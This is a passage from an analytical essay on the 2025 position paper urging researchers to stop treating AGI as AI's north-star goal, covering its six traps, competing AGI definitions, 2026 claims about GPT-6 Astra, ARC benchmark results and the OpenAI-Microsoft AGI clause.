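# "Stop treating AGI as the north-star goal of AI research": the six traps, the remedies and the replies

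## The paper, its thesis and the disputed meaning of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does one. People dispute how wide the range has to be and how well a system has to do on it. AGI is nonetheless the stated aim of some of the largest AI companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put it in its charter in 2018, and Google DeepMind has also described AGI as its long-term aim.

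In February 2025, 16 researchers posted *Position: Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, in which they argued that AGI is a bad aim for the field as a whole. The final version (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in July. ICML has a separate track for position papers, which defend a view about the field instead of reporting new experiments. The authors come from universities, companies and non-profits. They include Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Eryk Salvaggio, who was a visiting professor of humanities computing when the paper came out.

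A north-star goal is a single aim that guides a whole field's work. It affects ordinary decisions, such as how to measure progress. Researchers do this largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. A field that aims for AGI will value different benchmarks from one that aims for, say, better diagnosis of disease.

### Where the paper came from

In spring 2023 Talia Ringer, a computer scientist and one of the paper's 16 co-authors, proposed getting a very large group together to think about AGI and write a critique of it. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, the lead author, described the paper's origin in an interview with Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* He had not been much interested in AGI before Ringer's proposal. He and Leif Hancox-Li, another co-author, had been comparing criticisms of human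 intelligence testing with criticisms of how researchers evaluate AI, and were surprised to find that the two literatures reached the same conclusions.

In an earlier paper, *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argued that people cannot agree on what AGI means because they hold conflicting values. They treat intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at the same time. A doctor who calls a patient healthy, for example, reports some facts about a body and also approves of them. Similarly, anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour counts, and therefore which behaviour is worth having. AGI requires a second value judgement because it is also a technology, and people have to decide what technology is worth building.

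The three authors then sorted existing definitions by the choices behind them. OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work, so it leaves out whatever people value but do not pay for. Only some definitions include physical tasks. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make a cup of coffee, a test that a system confined to a screen would fail however clever it was. Definitions also differ on whether a machine must think somewhat like a human or only get the same results. The authors object to people presenting these choices as technical matters with a right answer, but they do not call any of the choices mistaken.

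The disagreement is probably not entirely about values. The three authors grant, for instance, that whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results is an empirical question. But evidence about that would not settle whether making coffee should count as a test of AGI.

### The thesis, and three claims that are not part of it

The 2025 paper identifies six "traps", or obstacles to choosing research goals well. The first is the Illusion of Consensus. Supercharging Bad Science and Generality Debt are about vague goals. Presuming Value-Neutrality is about hidden values, Goal Lottery about incentives, and Normalized Exclusion about the people who get no say. All six problems exist without talk of AGI, but such talk aggravates them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore argue that a focus on AGI "undermines our ability to choose effective goals" and that the research community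 should stop treating it as the north star. They want more goals, and more specific ones, chosen by a wider circle of people.

The argument depends most on its middle step. Speaking to Hendrix about the trap of bad science, Blili-Hamelin said that every problem in that part of the paper "exists independently of AGI". So it is no objection that vague goals and sloppy experiments also turn up in work on, for example, image recognition, because the authors already agree. But this concession also makes the thesis harder to support. Examples of bad AI research support it only if the research is worse than it would have been without AGI as a goal, and nobody can observe a field that never had that goal. The authors mostly describe mechanisms and give examples, which is normal for a position paper, but it means their case depends on how convincing each mechanism is.

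Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as the north-star goal of AI research, but they do not argue that it is impossible. Their objection would apply even if AGI were easy to build, because an achievable goal can still be a poor one. They also concede that they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps.

The paper also does not depend on AGI being far off. One of its 16 co-authors argued that separately in Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent*, citing the limitations of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, as a reason to think AGI is "hardly right around the corner". Rapid progress since then counts against that article but does little to weaken the paper. One could even argue that the choice of goal matters more if the goal is close.

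Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not think a concept is bad just because it is disputed. They wrote on the slides for their ICML talk that contested ideas "aren't a problem, unless people ignore these tensions". They argue that people who talk about AGI do ignore them, which is the subject of the first trap.

### The Illusion of Consensus

On their ICML slides, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe this trap as shared wording that leaves a "false impression of consensus" when people disagree about the goals. One example comes from the interview with Hendrix. On 21 January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump at the White House to expect AGI within his term. Mitchell wondered what listeners thought Son meant.

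An investor might take AGI to mean cheap labour, a general might think of weapons, and a psychologist might picture a machine that learns as a child does. They can all agree to pursue it without noticing that they want different things, because "intelligent" and "general" both sound like good qualities and the term doesn't show where their aims differ. Those aims still compete for the same money, staff and computing time, so somebody ends up choosing among them. Since everyone appears to want AGI, whoever chooses never has to defend the choice against the alternatives, and the disagreement about values remains without being debated.

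Some goals are then neglected even though no one has rejected them. Mitchell once worked at a company that made assistive technology, which aims to help a person do something. The breadth of a system's abilities is irrelevant to that aim. She told Hendrix that the analysis this work requires gets sidelined in favour of AGI.

The paper compares AGI with privacy and fairness, whose meanings people also dispute because they care about different things. The comparison shows what the authors would consider a healthy dispute. For example, a bank might use a model to decide on loans. One researcher thinks the model is fair if it approves the same share of applicants from each ethnic group, while another thinks it is fair if it makes mistakes at the same rate for each group. These standards can conflict, and fairness researchers say so, name the standard they are using and argue about which one suits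 the case. They keep using the word without settling its meaning. If AGI researchers did the same, this trap would mostly disappear.

There is decent evidence that consensus on AGI is missing. The co-author writing for Tech Policy Press cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 77% of respondents preferred to prioritise AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. The evidence that people mistakenly believe there is a consensus is weaker. Researchers who write about AGI often begin by admitting that no agreed definition exists, and Blili-Hamelin said he was surprised by how many thoughtful accounts of it he found. The trap seems more plausible as a description of politicians, investors and the public than of specialists. Specialists may still fall into a weaker form of it, in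 which they all know the definitions differ but speak of "progress towards AGI" as if it were one direction.

### Four definitions applied to one model

An appendix to the paper collects nearly twenty accounts of AGI and related ideas, going back to the 1970s. Applying four of them to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows how much the choice of account affects whether a system counts as AGI. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) reports that OpenAI says the model can lay out a printed circuit board, build a 3D city scene and draft a tax return, and that it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

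OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether Astra qualifies depends on what "most" covers. Much paid work consists of lifting, driving, cooking and caring for people, and a model that operates software does none of that. If the charter means work done at a computer, the case for Astra is much stronger, though "outperform" is still open to dispute. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI before companies took it up, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he could not do himself. An employer would probably call that outperforming him. Goertzel does not seem to think this settles much, because he finds the system still lacks a creative spark.

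François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to efficiently pick up new skills and solve novel problems that nobody designed or trained the system for. Current models have a strong claim to solving novel problems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that language models already had general intelligence years ago, since they could do things beyond their direct training, and he and Peter Norvig had published that view in 2023. Whether the models learn efficiently is more doubtful. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and would learn better than people do from far less. Astra probably fails by that standard. Chollet has also offered a practical test, which is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people and impossible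 for AI. This can be checked, although one new task of that kind would be enough to postpone the date.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and his co-author Michael Bhaskar use a far stricter definition, under which an AI reaches AGI only once it beats "the smartest humans" at every human cognitive skill. Astra does not qualify, since a single skill at which some person is still better is enough to rule it out. Agüera y Arcas would say that this defines superintelligence, and that a system's level of ability is separate from its generality. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

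The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that intelligence means nothing until someone specifies a domain of thought and action, and that arguments over whether machines may surpass people in general intelligence are "ill-framed and therefore sterile". On his view, one could ask whether Astra prepares tax returns more accurately than an accountant, but the question of whether it is generally intelligent has no answer.

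So, depending on the definition, the same model is arguably AGI, probably not AGI, certainly not AGI, or not the kind of thing that could be AGI. Better test results would help with the first two verdicts, but not with choosing between the definitions.

### The claims of 2026

The problem became practical when OpenAI launched Astra. At a press briefing that day, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, left it to others to decide whether the model qualified as AGI, but added, "I think we're there." Constantin (2026) gives the quotation in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, drawing on a Washington Post report. Fried reported that Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

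Journalists covering the launch disagreed about what Brockman was claiming. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, whereas Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, uses the charter's wording about economically valuable work. A system could meet the second definition without meeting the first. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He added that the term was no longer tied to a trigger in a contract, meaning OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. Press reports in December 2024 had said that the two companies privately defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, which is very different from the charter's definition.

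A few weeks later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal that AGI was still two to three years away, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), reported that in April 2026 he had thought AGI very likely within five years, and that two months later he said three to five. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, which checks whether an AI that knows only the physics of 1911 could arrive at general relativity. A model could fail this test even if it could do most of the world's office work.

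The September headline that AGI had arrived and the October headline that it was up to three years away could both be true, because Brockman and Hassabis are using the word for different things. Someone who saw only the headlines would reasonably conclude that one of the men was wrong about the technology. Perhaps one is, but neither statement shows that they disagree about what Astra can do. This is good evidence for part of the first trap, because a shared word hid a difference in standards. It fits the other part less well, since Brockman told reporters that the term was fuzzy.

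In the March 2025 interview, Mitchell told Hendrix that "people will declare that AGI has been achieved". She said the money already spent gave them a massive incentive to do so, and that organisations would soon make the claim and try to profit from it. Eighteen months later the president of OpenAI came close to making that claim at a product launch, though he spoke for himself and stopped short of a formal declaration. Mitchell deserves credit for the forecast, but the episode is weaker support for her explanation. An enthusiast who expected the technology to improve quickly would have predicted the same announcement, and Hassabis, whose company has also spent heavily, has not made one.

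In the same interview, she advised policymakers to ignore such declarations and ask what a system is supposed to be useful for, and what its makers would have to demonstrate to show that it is.

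## Vague goals and weak science, and the remedy of specific goals

Mitchell's advice to policymakers is close to the 2025 paper's advice to researchers, who should state exactly what a system is meant to do and how anyone could tell whether it does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the goal of AGI gets in the way of this, and two of their six traps explain why. Supercharging Bad Science is about experiments and the claims researchers draw from them, and Generality Debt is about decisions that developers put off because they expect their system to do everything.

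### Supercharging Bad Science

Underspecification means leaving a goal or concept so vague that no result could clearly count for or against it. Suppose a lab announces that its new model is closer to AGI because it scores higher on a maths test. The lab could have made the same announcement if the model had instead become worse at maths and better at conversation.

A vague concept also makes it hard to check whether a test measures the right thing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this external validity, though psychologists more often call it construct validity. Their standard example is a benchmark for "language understanding". A model may score well because the questions contain patterns that reveal the answers, and researchers disagree about whether a high score shows any understanding.

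The paper's other examples involve more ambitious terms, such as "imagination." Fei and colleagues claimed evidence of it in 2022 after reporting that their model could link specific objects with a more general visual context. That observation may be correct, but people also use imagination to plan, pretend and picture things that do not exist, and the experiment did not test any of these abilities.

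"World model" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a working simulation that a system uses to predict events, or just internal values that correlate with facts about the world. Gurnee and Tegmark found that they could estimate the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal activity of language models, and described this as evidence of a world model. Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, responded with experiments on other models that might invite similar claims, to show how not to interpret such results. If a model that nobody considers intelligent contains the same kind of pattern, the pattern is weak evidence of intelligence.

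Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also complain that AI researchers confuse science with engineering. An engineer can be satisfied that a system works, whereas a scientist wants to know whether it works for the expected reason. Salvaggio told Hendrix about Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who in the 1990s studied the builders of expert systems, an earlier kind of AI. She found that they were mostly answering the question "Does it work?" Salvaggio thinks people still do this with new models, and that when a model works, they take this as confirmation of their theory about why.

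A scientific test needs a null hypothesis, usually that a new method makes no difference, and an effect size, which is how big the difference is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, following Altmeyer and colleagues, say that AI papers often state neither. For example, a new training method might raise a benchmark score from 81% to 82%. The gain could be useful engineering, but it is weak evidence that the method teaches a model to reason until the researchers say how much scores vary between identical training runs and what they would have concluded from no gain at all. Without a stated hypothesis, they can decide afterwards which theory the result supports.

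The remaining problem is that researchers present exploratory work as confirmatory. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, while exploratory research looks for new ones. Herrmann and colleagues, whom the paper cites, argue that most machine learning experiments are exploratory, but that researchers set them up to confirm an unstated hypothesis that their own method is better.

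Exploration is useful, but a pattern found by exploring is weaker evidence than one predicted beforehand. Suppose a team tests a model for 20 unrelated abilities it lacks, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one test comes out positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the team had chosen a single ability beforehand and tested only that, the chance would have been 5%. A reader who sees only the positive result cannot tell whether the team ran 20 tests or just the one it had planned.

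Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that bringing AGI into a confirmatory claim makes it harder to tell what the claim is. Almost any of the 20 abilities could pass for a sign of general intelligence, so the team could claim afterwards to have predicted the one it found.

### Generality Debt

Programmers use "technical debt" to describe a shortcut that saves work now but creates more later, such as copying the same code into ten places and then having to make every future change ten times. By analogy, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use "Generality Debt" to describe relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone engineering, scientific or social decisions.

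A company that builds software to sort emergency calls, for instance, has to decide which mistakes are worst, which languages to cover and when to hand a call to a person. A company that builds a general assistant can skip these decisions, but somebody still has to make them when the assistant is used to sort emergency calls.

The meaning of "general" is also unclear. The paper lists eight senses from the research literature. A system might count as general because it does many tasks, because people could train it for any task, or because it copes with tasks and data that were absent from its training. It might also count as general because it accepts many kinds of input, such as text, images and tables, or because it does things that surprise people. In the other three senses, a general system has a variety of goals, accepts problems in a general language, or has a general internal representation.

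A system can easily be general in one of these senses but not another. A program that plays 50 games does many tasks but may be useless at a new one. A program that can learn any board game from scratch may need retraining for each game and be able to play only one at a time. Surprise depends on the audience as well as the system, so a model could become less general in that sense just because people got used to it. Two labs could both report that their models had become more general but be describing unrelated changes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a finding by Paolo and colleagues that most papers do not define generality even when their argument depends on it.

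Mitchell told Hendrix that this vagueness starts with the training data. Developers collect newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, and call the collection general without examining what is in it. As a result, she said, they cannot reasonably predict how the system will behave.

The debt is most obvious in testing. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, such as a lift's maximum load or a medicine's approved dose. The paper cites Gebru and Torres, who point out that this is hard to do for a system whose makers advertise it as a universal algorithm for any environment. Testers can try it on some tasks, but they cannot draw a representative sample from a set of tasks that nobody has defined. Even the broadest benchmarks have this problem. The paper also cites Saxon and colleagues, who argue that these benchmarks are in practice collections of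 specific tasks, each of which may measure something properly without matching what users need.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, adds that definitions requiring a system to match or exceed human performance across tasks do not settle which tests to use, how to combine the scores or what counts as success. Whoever claims to have built AGI has to make these choices, and so sets the test that their own system must pass. Their scores may be accurate, but the result is only as general as the tasks they picked.

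### Goal specificity, with a worked example

The paper's first recommendation is that researchers use highly specific language about their scientific, engineering and social goals. People can judge whether a goal is worthwhile only if they know what it is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn of "conceptual arbitrage", in which developers can use a vague goal to advance their own goals because they decide the details of what gets built. Outsiders may then assume the system does something it doesn't.

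The paper does not work through an example, so the following one is invented. It turns the claim "this model is a step towards AGI" into something a housing charity could use.

| Part of the claim | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Task | Find legal defects in photographs of eviction notices |
| Users | The charity's volunteer advisers, who are not lawyers |
| Comparison | Similar advisers who use the charity's existing checklist |
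| Threshold | On 400 new notices, of which housing lawyers judge 100 to be defective, advisers with the model miss at most half as many defective notices as advisers with the checklist, and raise no more false alarms |
| Refuting result | Advisers with the model miss more than half as many, or raise more false alarms |

If the developers publish this before running the test, they avoid most of the problems above. Readers know what the test measures and who it is for. The null hypothesis is that the model helps no more than the checklist, and the threshold is the effect size the developers have promised. The test is confirmatory because they fixed the claim in advance.

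The rewriting also reveals a value judgement that nobody could have debated if the goal were just "a step towards AGI". This charity will not accept more false alarms in order to catch more defective notices. Another charity might, because a tenant who wrongly loses a home suffers more than a lawyer who wastes an hour.

A specific claim can still be uncertain. If the advisers with the checklist miss 30 of the 100 defective notices and those with the model miss 15, the model only just passes. The margin of error on 15 out of 100 is about seven either way, so the charity should probably ask for a bigger test before relying on the result.

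The new claim does change the subject from breadth to eviction notices, and someone who cares about AGI might object to that. But a claim about breadth can also be specific. For example, the developers could draw 500 tasks at random from a published list of office work, have professionals do the same tasks, and say beforehand how many the model has to do as well as the professionals. The first recommendation therefore counts against vague versions of AGI, and the case against a well-defined version has to come from elsewhere in the paper.

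### Whether talk of AGI makes the science worse

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show fairly convincingly that these faults are common in AI research, but most of their evidence does not show whether pursuing AGI makes them worse. The dispute about language-understanding benchmarks does not depend on anyone pursuing AGI. Herrmann and colleagues criticise empirical machine learning as a whole, and the complaint about missing hypotheses applies just as well to a paper on recognising road signs. Fei and colleagues are a better example because they put AGI in their paper's title and made the claim about imagination. But one paper cannot show that its authors would have been more careful with a different goal.

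Altmeyer and colleagues come closest to explaining why AGI in particular should cause trouble. They say that successful AGI has to look human-like, which tempts researchers to see human qualities in a model and to favour evidence for what they already believe. Strong claims also make good sales pitches, and the press is used to presenting AI through science fiction. This explanation is plausible and fits the examples of imagination and world models well. It does less to explain why a researcher would fail to report an effect size, which also happens in many fields that have no association with science fiction.

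Weak science may also have other causes. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that much AI development happens quickly, is hard to tell apart from marketing, and serves the interests of the people making the claims. All of that would remain if companies dropped the word AGI and kept selling the same products. In the same interview, Mitchell said that under the pursuit of AGI "all of that rigorous science is abandoned", which is a stronger claim than the paper makes or its evidence supports.

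A fairly simple study could test whether AGI makes these faults worse. It would match papers that present their results as progress towards AGI with papers that do not, from the same year, on similar topics and from similar institutions. It would then count how often each group defines its main terms, states a hypothesis in advance and reports an effect size. The matching would be imperfect, because researchers drawn to AGI may differ in other ways. But if the two groups scored the same, it would be hard to believe that AGI makes these faults much worse. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite no such comparison. Their claim that AGI aggravates these problems is reasonable for vague concepts but mostly unsupported for the other two.

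### Specific results from general-purpose models

A different difficulty for Generality Debt is that general-purpose models have started to produce very specific results. On 23 November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, such as towns that need cables. An algorithm is linear-time if its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and deterministic if it makes no random choices.

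Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the goal had been open for decades. Researchers already had a linear-time algorithm that used randomness. They also had a deterministic algorithm that was very slightly slower than linear, by a factor that stays below five for any network anyone could build. Khanna, Putterman and Song closed that gap. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model OpenAI launched in September, had generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the work and then simplified it.

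In another case, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture from 1946, in which the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most experts had agreed with him for eight decades, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. OpenAI says it used a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. In October 2026 the company released a broad range of further results from one internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, along with formal proofs that a computer can check.

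A critic of the paper could argue that it was useful to put off deciding what the model was for. If OpenAI had been required to list its models' uses in advance, it probably wouldn't have thought of spanning trees. Three computer scientists later found that use without OpenAI having to foresee it. The analogy with debt leaves out what the borrower gets in return, which can be a good reason to borrow.

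Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reply that the scientific result depended on having a checkable goal. Computer scientists had stated the spanning-tree problem precisely long before the model existed, so everyone knew what would count as a solution, and the authors could verify the one they got. They never needed a definition of AGI, and calling the work a step towards AGI would not have made the paper more convincing. Aaronson (2026) includes a qualification in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that supports this reply. He writes that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are "well-defined enough to judge".

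The reply works well for Supercharging Bad Science. Whatever OpenAI was aiming at, Khanna, Putterman and Song's claim was good science because it was about as specific as a claim can be. The reply works less well for Generality Debt, because that trap concerns what developers build as well as what people say about it. The model was useful partly because OpenAI had not built it for one purpose, so specific claims and general tools seem compatible.

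What remains of the trap probably concerns where the tools are used. Mathematics is unusually well suited to a system that nobody fully understands, because a person or a computer can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. There is no such check for advice to a tenant or the sorting of an emergency call. Someone has to decide what a good answer is and then test whether the model gives it. Developers can postpone that work by calling a system general, and the mathematical results do not reduce it.

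They do not show that AGI is a good north star, either. A company could build general-purpose models because they are useful, without any view about AGI. The ambition to build AGI may have attracted the money and staff that made these models possible, but defenders of the goal find it as hard as critics do to show what would have happened without it.

### What would count against the paper

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want refutable claims, so it is fair to ask what would refute theirs. Yang, Li and Liu (2026) asked this question of position papers in general in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*. They audited the 191 publicly accessible position papers submitted in 2025 to ICML and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. They had an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, label each paper three times and used the majority label.

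The classifier labelled 143 of the 191 papers (74.9%) "reformist", meaning that they mainly propose adjusting an existing practice. Another 33 were "normative", meaning that they call for a new direction for the field. The other 15 described the state of the field or made predictions. Only one paper explicitly stated what observation would undermine its position, although the classifier identified a possible refutation for every paper.

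These labels are decent but not exact. A human annotator who had not seen the model's answers chose the same type of claim 81% of the time. The sample also leaves out rejected papers that their authors withdrew. Neither problem is likely to overturn a majority of three-quarters.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* is in the audit, among the papers ICML accepted. Yang and colleagues give only totals for the 191, so we don't know how they classed it. Their definitions would allow either reformist or normative. Asking researchers to be more specific sounds reformist, but a paper about which goals a field should pursue better fits their description of normative work.

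Yang and colleagues do not name the one paper with an explicit refutation condition. It is very unlikely to be this one, because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss an opposing view at length without saying what evidence would change their minds. Nearly every other paper in the sample omits this too, so it would be harsh to single them out. Yang and colleagues also note that a claim about what a field should prioritise is much harder to check than a claim that a benchmark is flawed.

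Still, the omission is more awkward for authors who criticise AI research for making claims that can't be refuted, and it would have been easy to fix. Yang and colleagues propose that every position paper include one sentence naming the observation that would undermine its central claim. For the part of the thesis about bad science, that sentence could have been: "We would be wrong if papers framed around AGI defined their terms, stated their hypotheses and reported effect sizes as often as comparable papers that never mention it."

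## Hidden values, incentives and exclusion, and the remedies of pluralism and inclusion

The 2025 paper's remaining three traps concern the choice of research goals. A researcher could define every term, fix a hypothesis in advance and report an effect size, and still be working towards a goal that was not worth choosing.

### Presuming Value-Neutrality

People fall into this trap when they present a goal as purely technical although it depends on political, social or ethical choices. In 2007, for example, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed "universal intelligence", a mathematical measure for comparing agents of any kind. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that this and similar proposals do not examine the values built into their definitions of intelligence.

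Any single score for intelligence depends on values, because someone has to decide how much each ability counts. Suppose system A scores 90 at planning and 40 at comforting people in distress, while system B scores 60 and 80. If the two abilities count equally, B is rated more intelligent, by 70 to 65. If planning counts for three-quarters of the total, A is rated more intelligent, by 77.5 to 65. The weights express a view about which ability matters more, so more testing would not reveal the correct ones.

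Even a statistical definition of intelligence requires somebody to choose the tests. The paper cites Warne and Burningham, who prefer a purely statistical definition of human intelligence because cultural definitions vary. The weights could then come from the correlations between people's test scores, but if the tests leave out other people's feelings, the score will not reflect them.

Legg and Hutter could reasonably reply that they were defining a quantity, not telling anyone to maximise it, just as a physicist who defines energy is not recommending more of it. The definition may be harmless until a company adopts the quantity as its goal. The company then needs a separate reason to think more of it would be good, which is easy to forget because the word "intelligence" already sounds like praise.

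### Goal Lottery

A goal can also become popular for reasons that have little to do with its merit. The paper borrows the idea of a lottery from Hooker, who argued in 2021 that a "hardware lottery" helped to revive deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Researchers had neglected deep learning for decades, while the AI industry invested heavily in expert systems. Then chips that do many calculations at once, which suit deep learning, became widely available.

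This shows that luck can decide what researchers work on, but it is a poor fit as a precedent for the case against AGI. The hardware favoured a method rather than a goal like AGI, and that method, deep learning, turned out to deserve its success. By the paper's own definition, a goal falls into the trap only if it also lacks scientific, engineering or social merit, so showing that investors like AGI is not enough.

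Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticise the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. They say it reduces complicated social and scientific questions to money. The definition also describes what investors want to pay for, so its popularity with them is poor evidence that it is a good goal, though it doesn't show that it is a bad one.

Their other example is SOTA-chasing, which means pursuing the top ("state of the art") benchmark score for its own sake. A high score can be misleading because the test questions leaked into the training data, because developers tuned the system to the quirks of the test, or because real users' data differ from the test data. Researchers still chase records because they bring reputation and money.

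### The ARC benchmark

Chollet's ARC benchmark consists of visual puzzles that are new to the system, so memorised knowledge should help little. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recognise it as an attempt to counter the narrowing of AI research, but they doubt that its benefits outweigh the SOTA-chasing that comes with so much media attention.

Scores have risen quickly since. The winning entry in the 2025 contest solved 24.03% of the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark's second version. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25%. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, had by then released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out.

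Results on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's standard harness lets a model choose what notes to keep as it plays, while a "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
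| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's launch announcement highlighted the 99.9%, as EconoTimes (2026) reported. "Stop treating AGI as the north-star goal of AI research" raises concerns about this kind of marketing. But Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. A harness cannot work out the rules of a game by itself, and ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

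An earlier episode is better evidence that the scores can mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, yet scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3. Its scores tripled after OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses long conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Anyone who treated the original score as a measure of distance from AGI would have badly underestimated the model.

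ARC also seems to have encouraged some unusual research, which is evidence against the paper's doubts. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for far less than a cent per task. Combining it with the previous year's leading neural entry gave 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Faisal adds that all the winning solutions are open source and run offline, and that a model with only 76 million parameters reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. This work on a benchmark named for AGI is close to the variety that the paper calls for.

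The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. It intends each version to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, so it expects to replace each test once AI beats it. But Chollet's practical test for AGI relied on tasks that are easy for people, and most people do not find it easy to invent new ideas. If the new tasks are hard for ordinary people too, a low score will no longer show the same kind of gap.

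### Normalized Exclusion

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues divide this trap into the exclusion of communities, of disciplines and of people without enough computing power.

Excluding communities can make products worse as well as unfair. The paper's example is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas. The fault came to light in 2015, and the authors say it was still occurring more than eight years later. They think AGI makes exclusion worse because its proponents promise systems for countless communities, but the research includes few of them. A hospital that builds a scheduling tool can consult its own nurses and patients, but when a company builds something for everyone, it isn't obvious whom to consult.

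AI research can exclude experts from other disciplines. Researchers may treat doctors or teachers as a source of data instead of asking them what is worth building. The paper gives two reasons why the goal of AGI makes this worse. Researchers claim to be recreating human intelligence while ignoring what psychologists and cognitive scientists have argued about it. They also claim that their systems can replace experts in many fields, and journalists repeat this without asking the experts.

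The paper dismisses "models that are allegedly experts in everything". That skepticism has held up poorly, in mathematics at least, but this does little to weaken the argument about goals. A model's ability to prove a theorem or read a scan better than a specialist doesn't determine which theorems or diseases deserve attention.

The argument about computing power is the most concrete of the three. The amount needed to train leading models has doubled every few months, and even top universities have only a fraction of what large companies have. The owners of the computers decide what to train on them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say the disparity is starkest in the pursuit of AGI because current efforts rely on scale. This is probably true, but companies would still want enormous models if they only wanted to sell a better assistant, so dropping AGI as a goal might not shrink the gap much.

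### The $100 billion agreement and its replacement

The paper's main example of a narrow group defining AGI for everyone is the private agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces it to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, so a lot of money depended on how AGI was defined.

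The Information reported in December 2024 that under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this a stark departure from OpenAI's public definition. That is a little too strong, because according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement also required the systems to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

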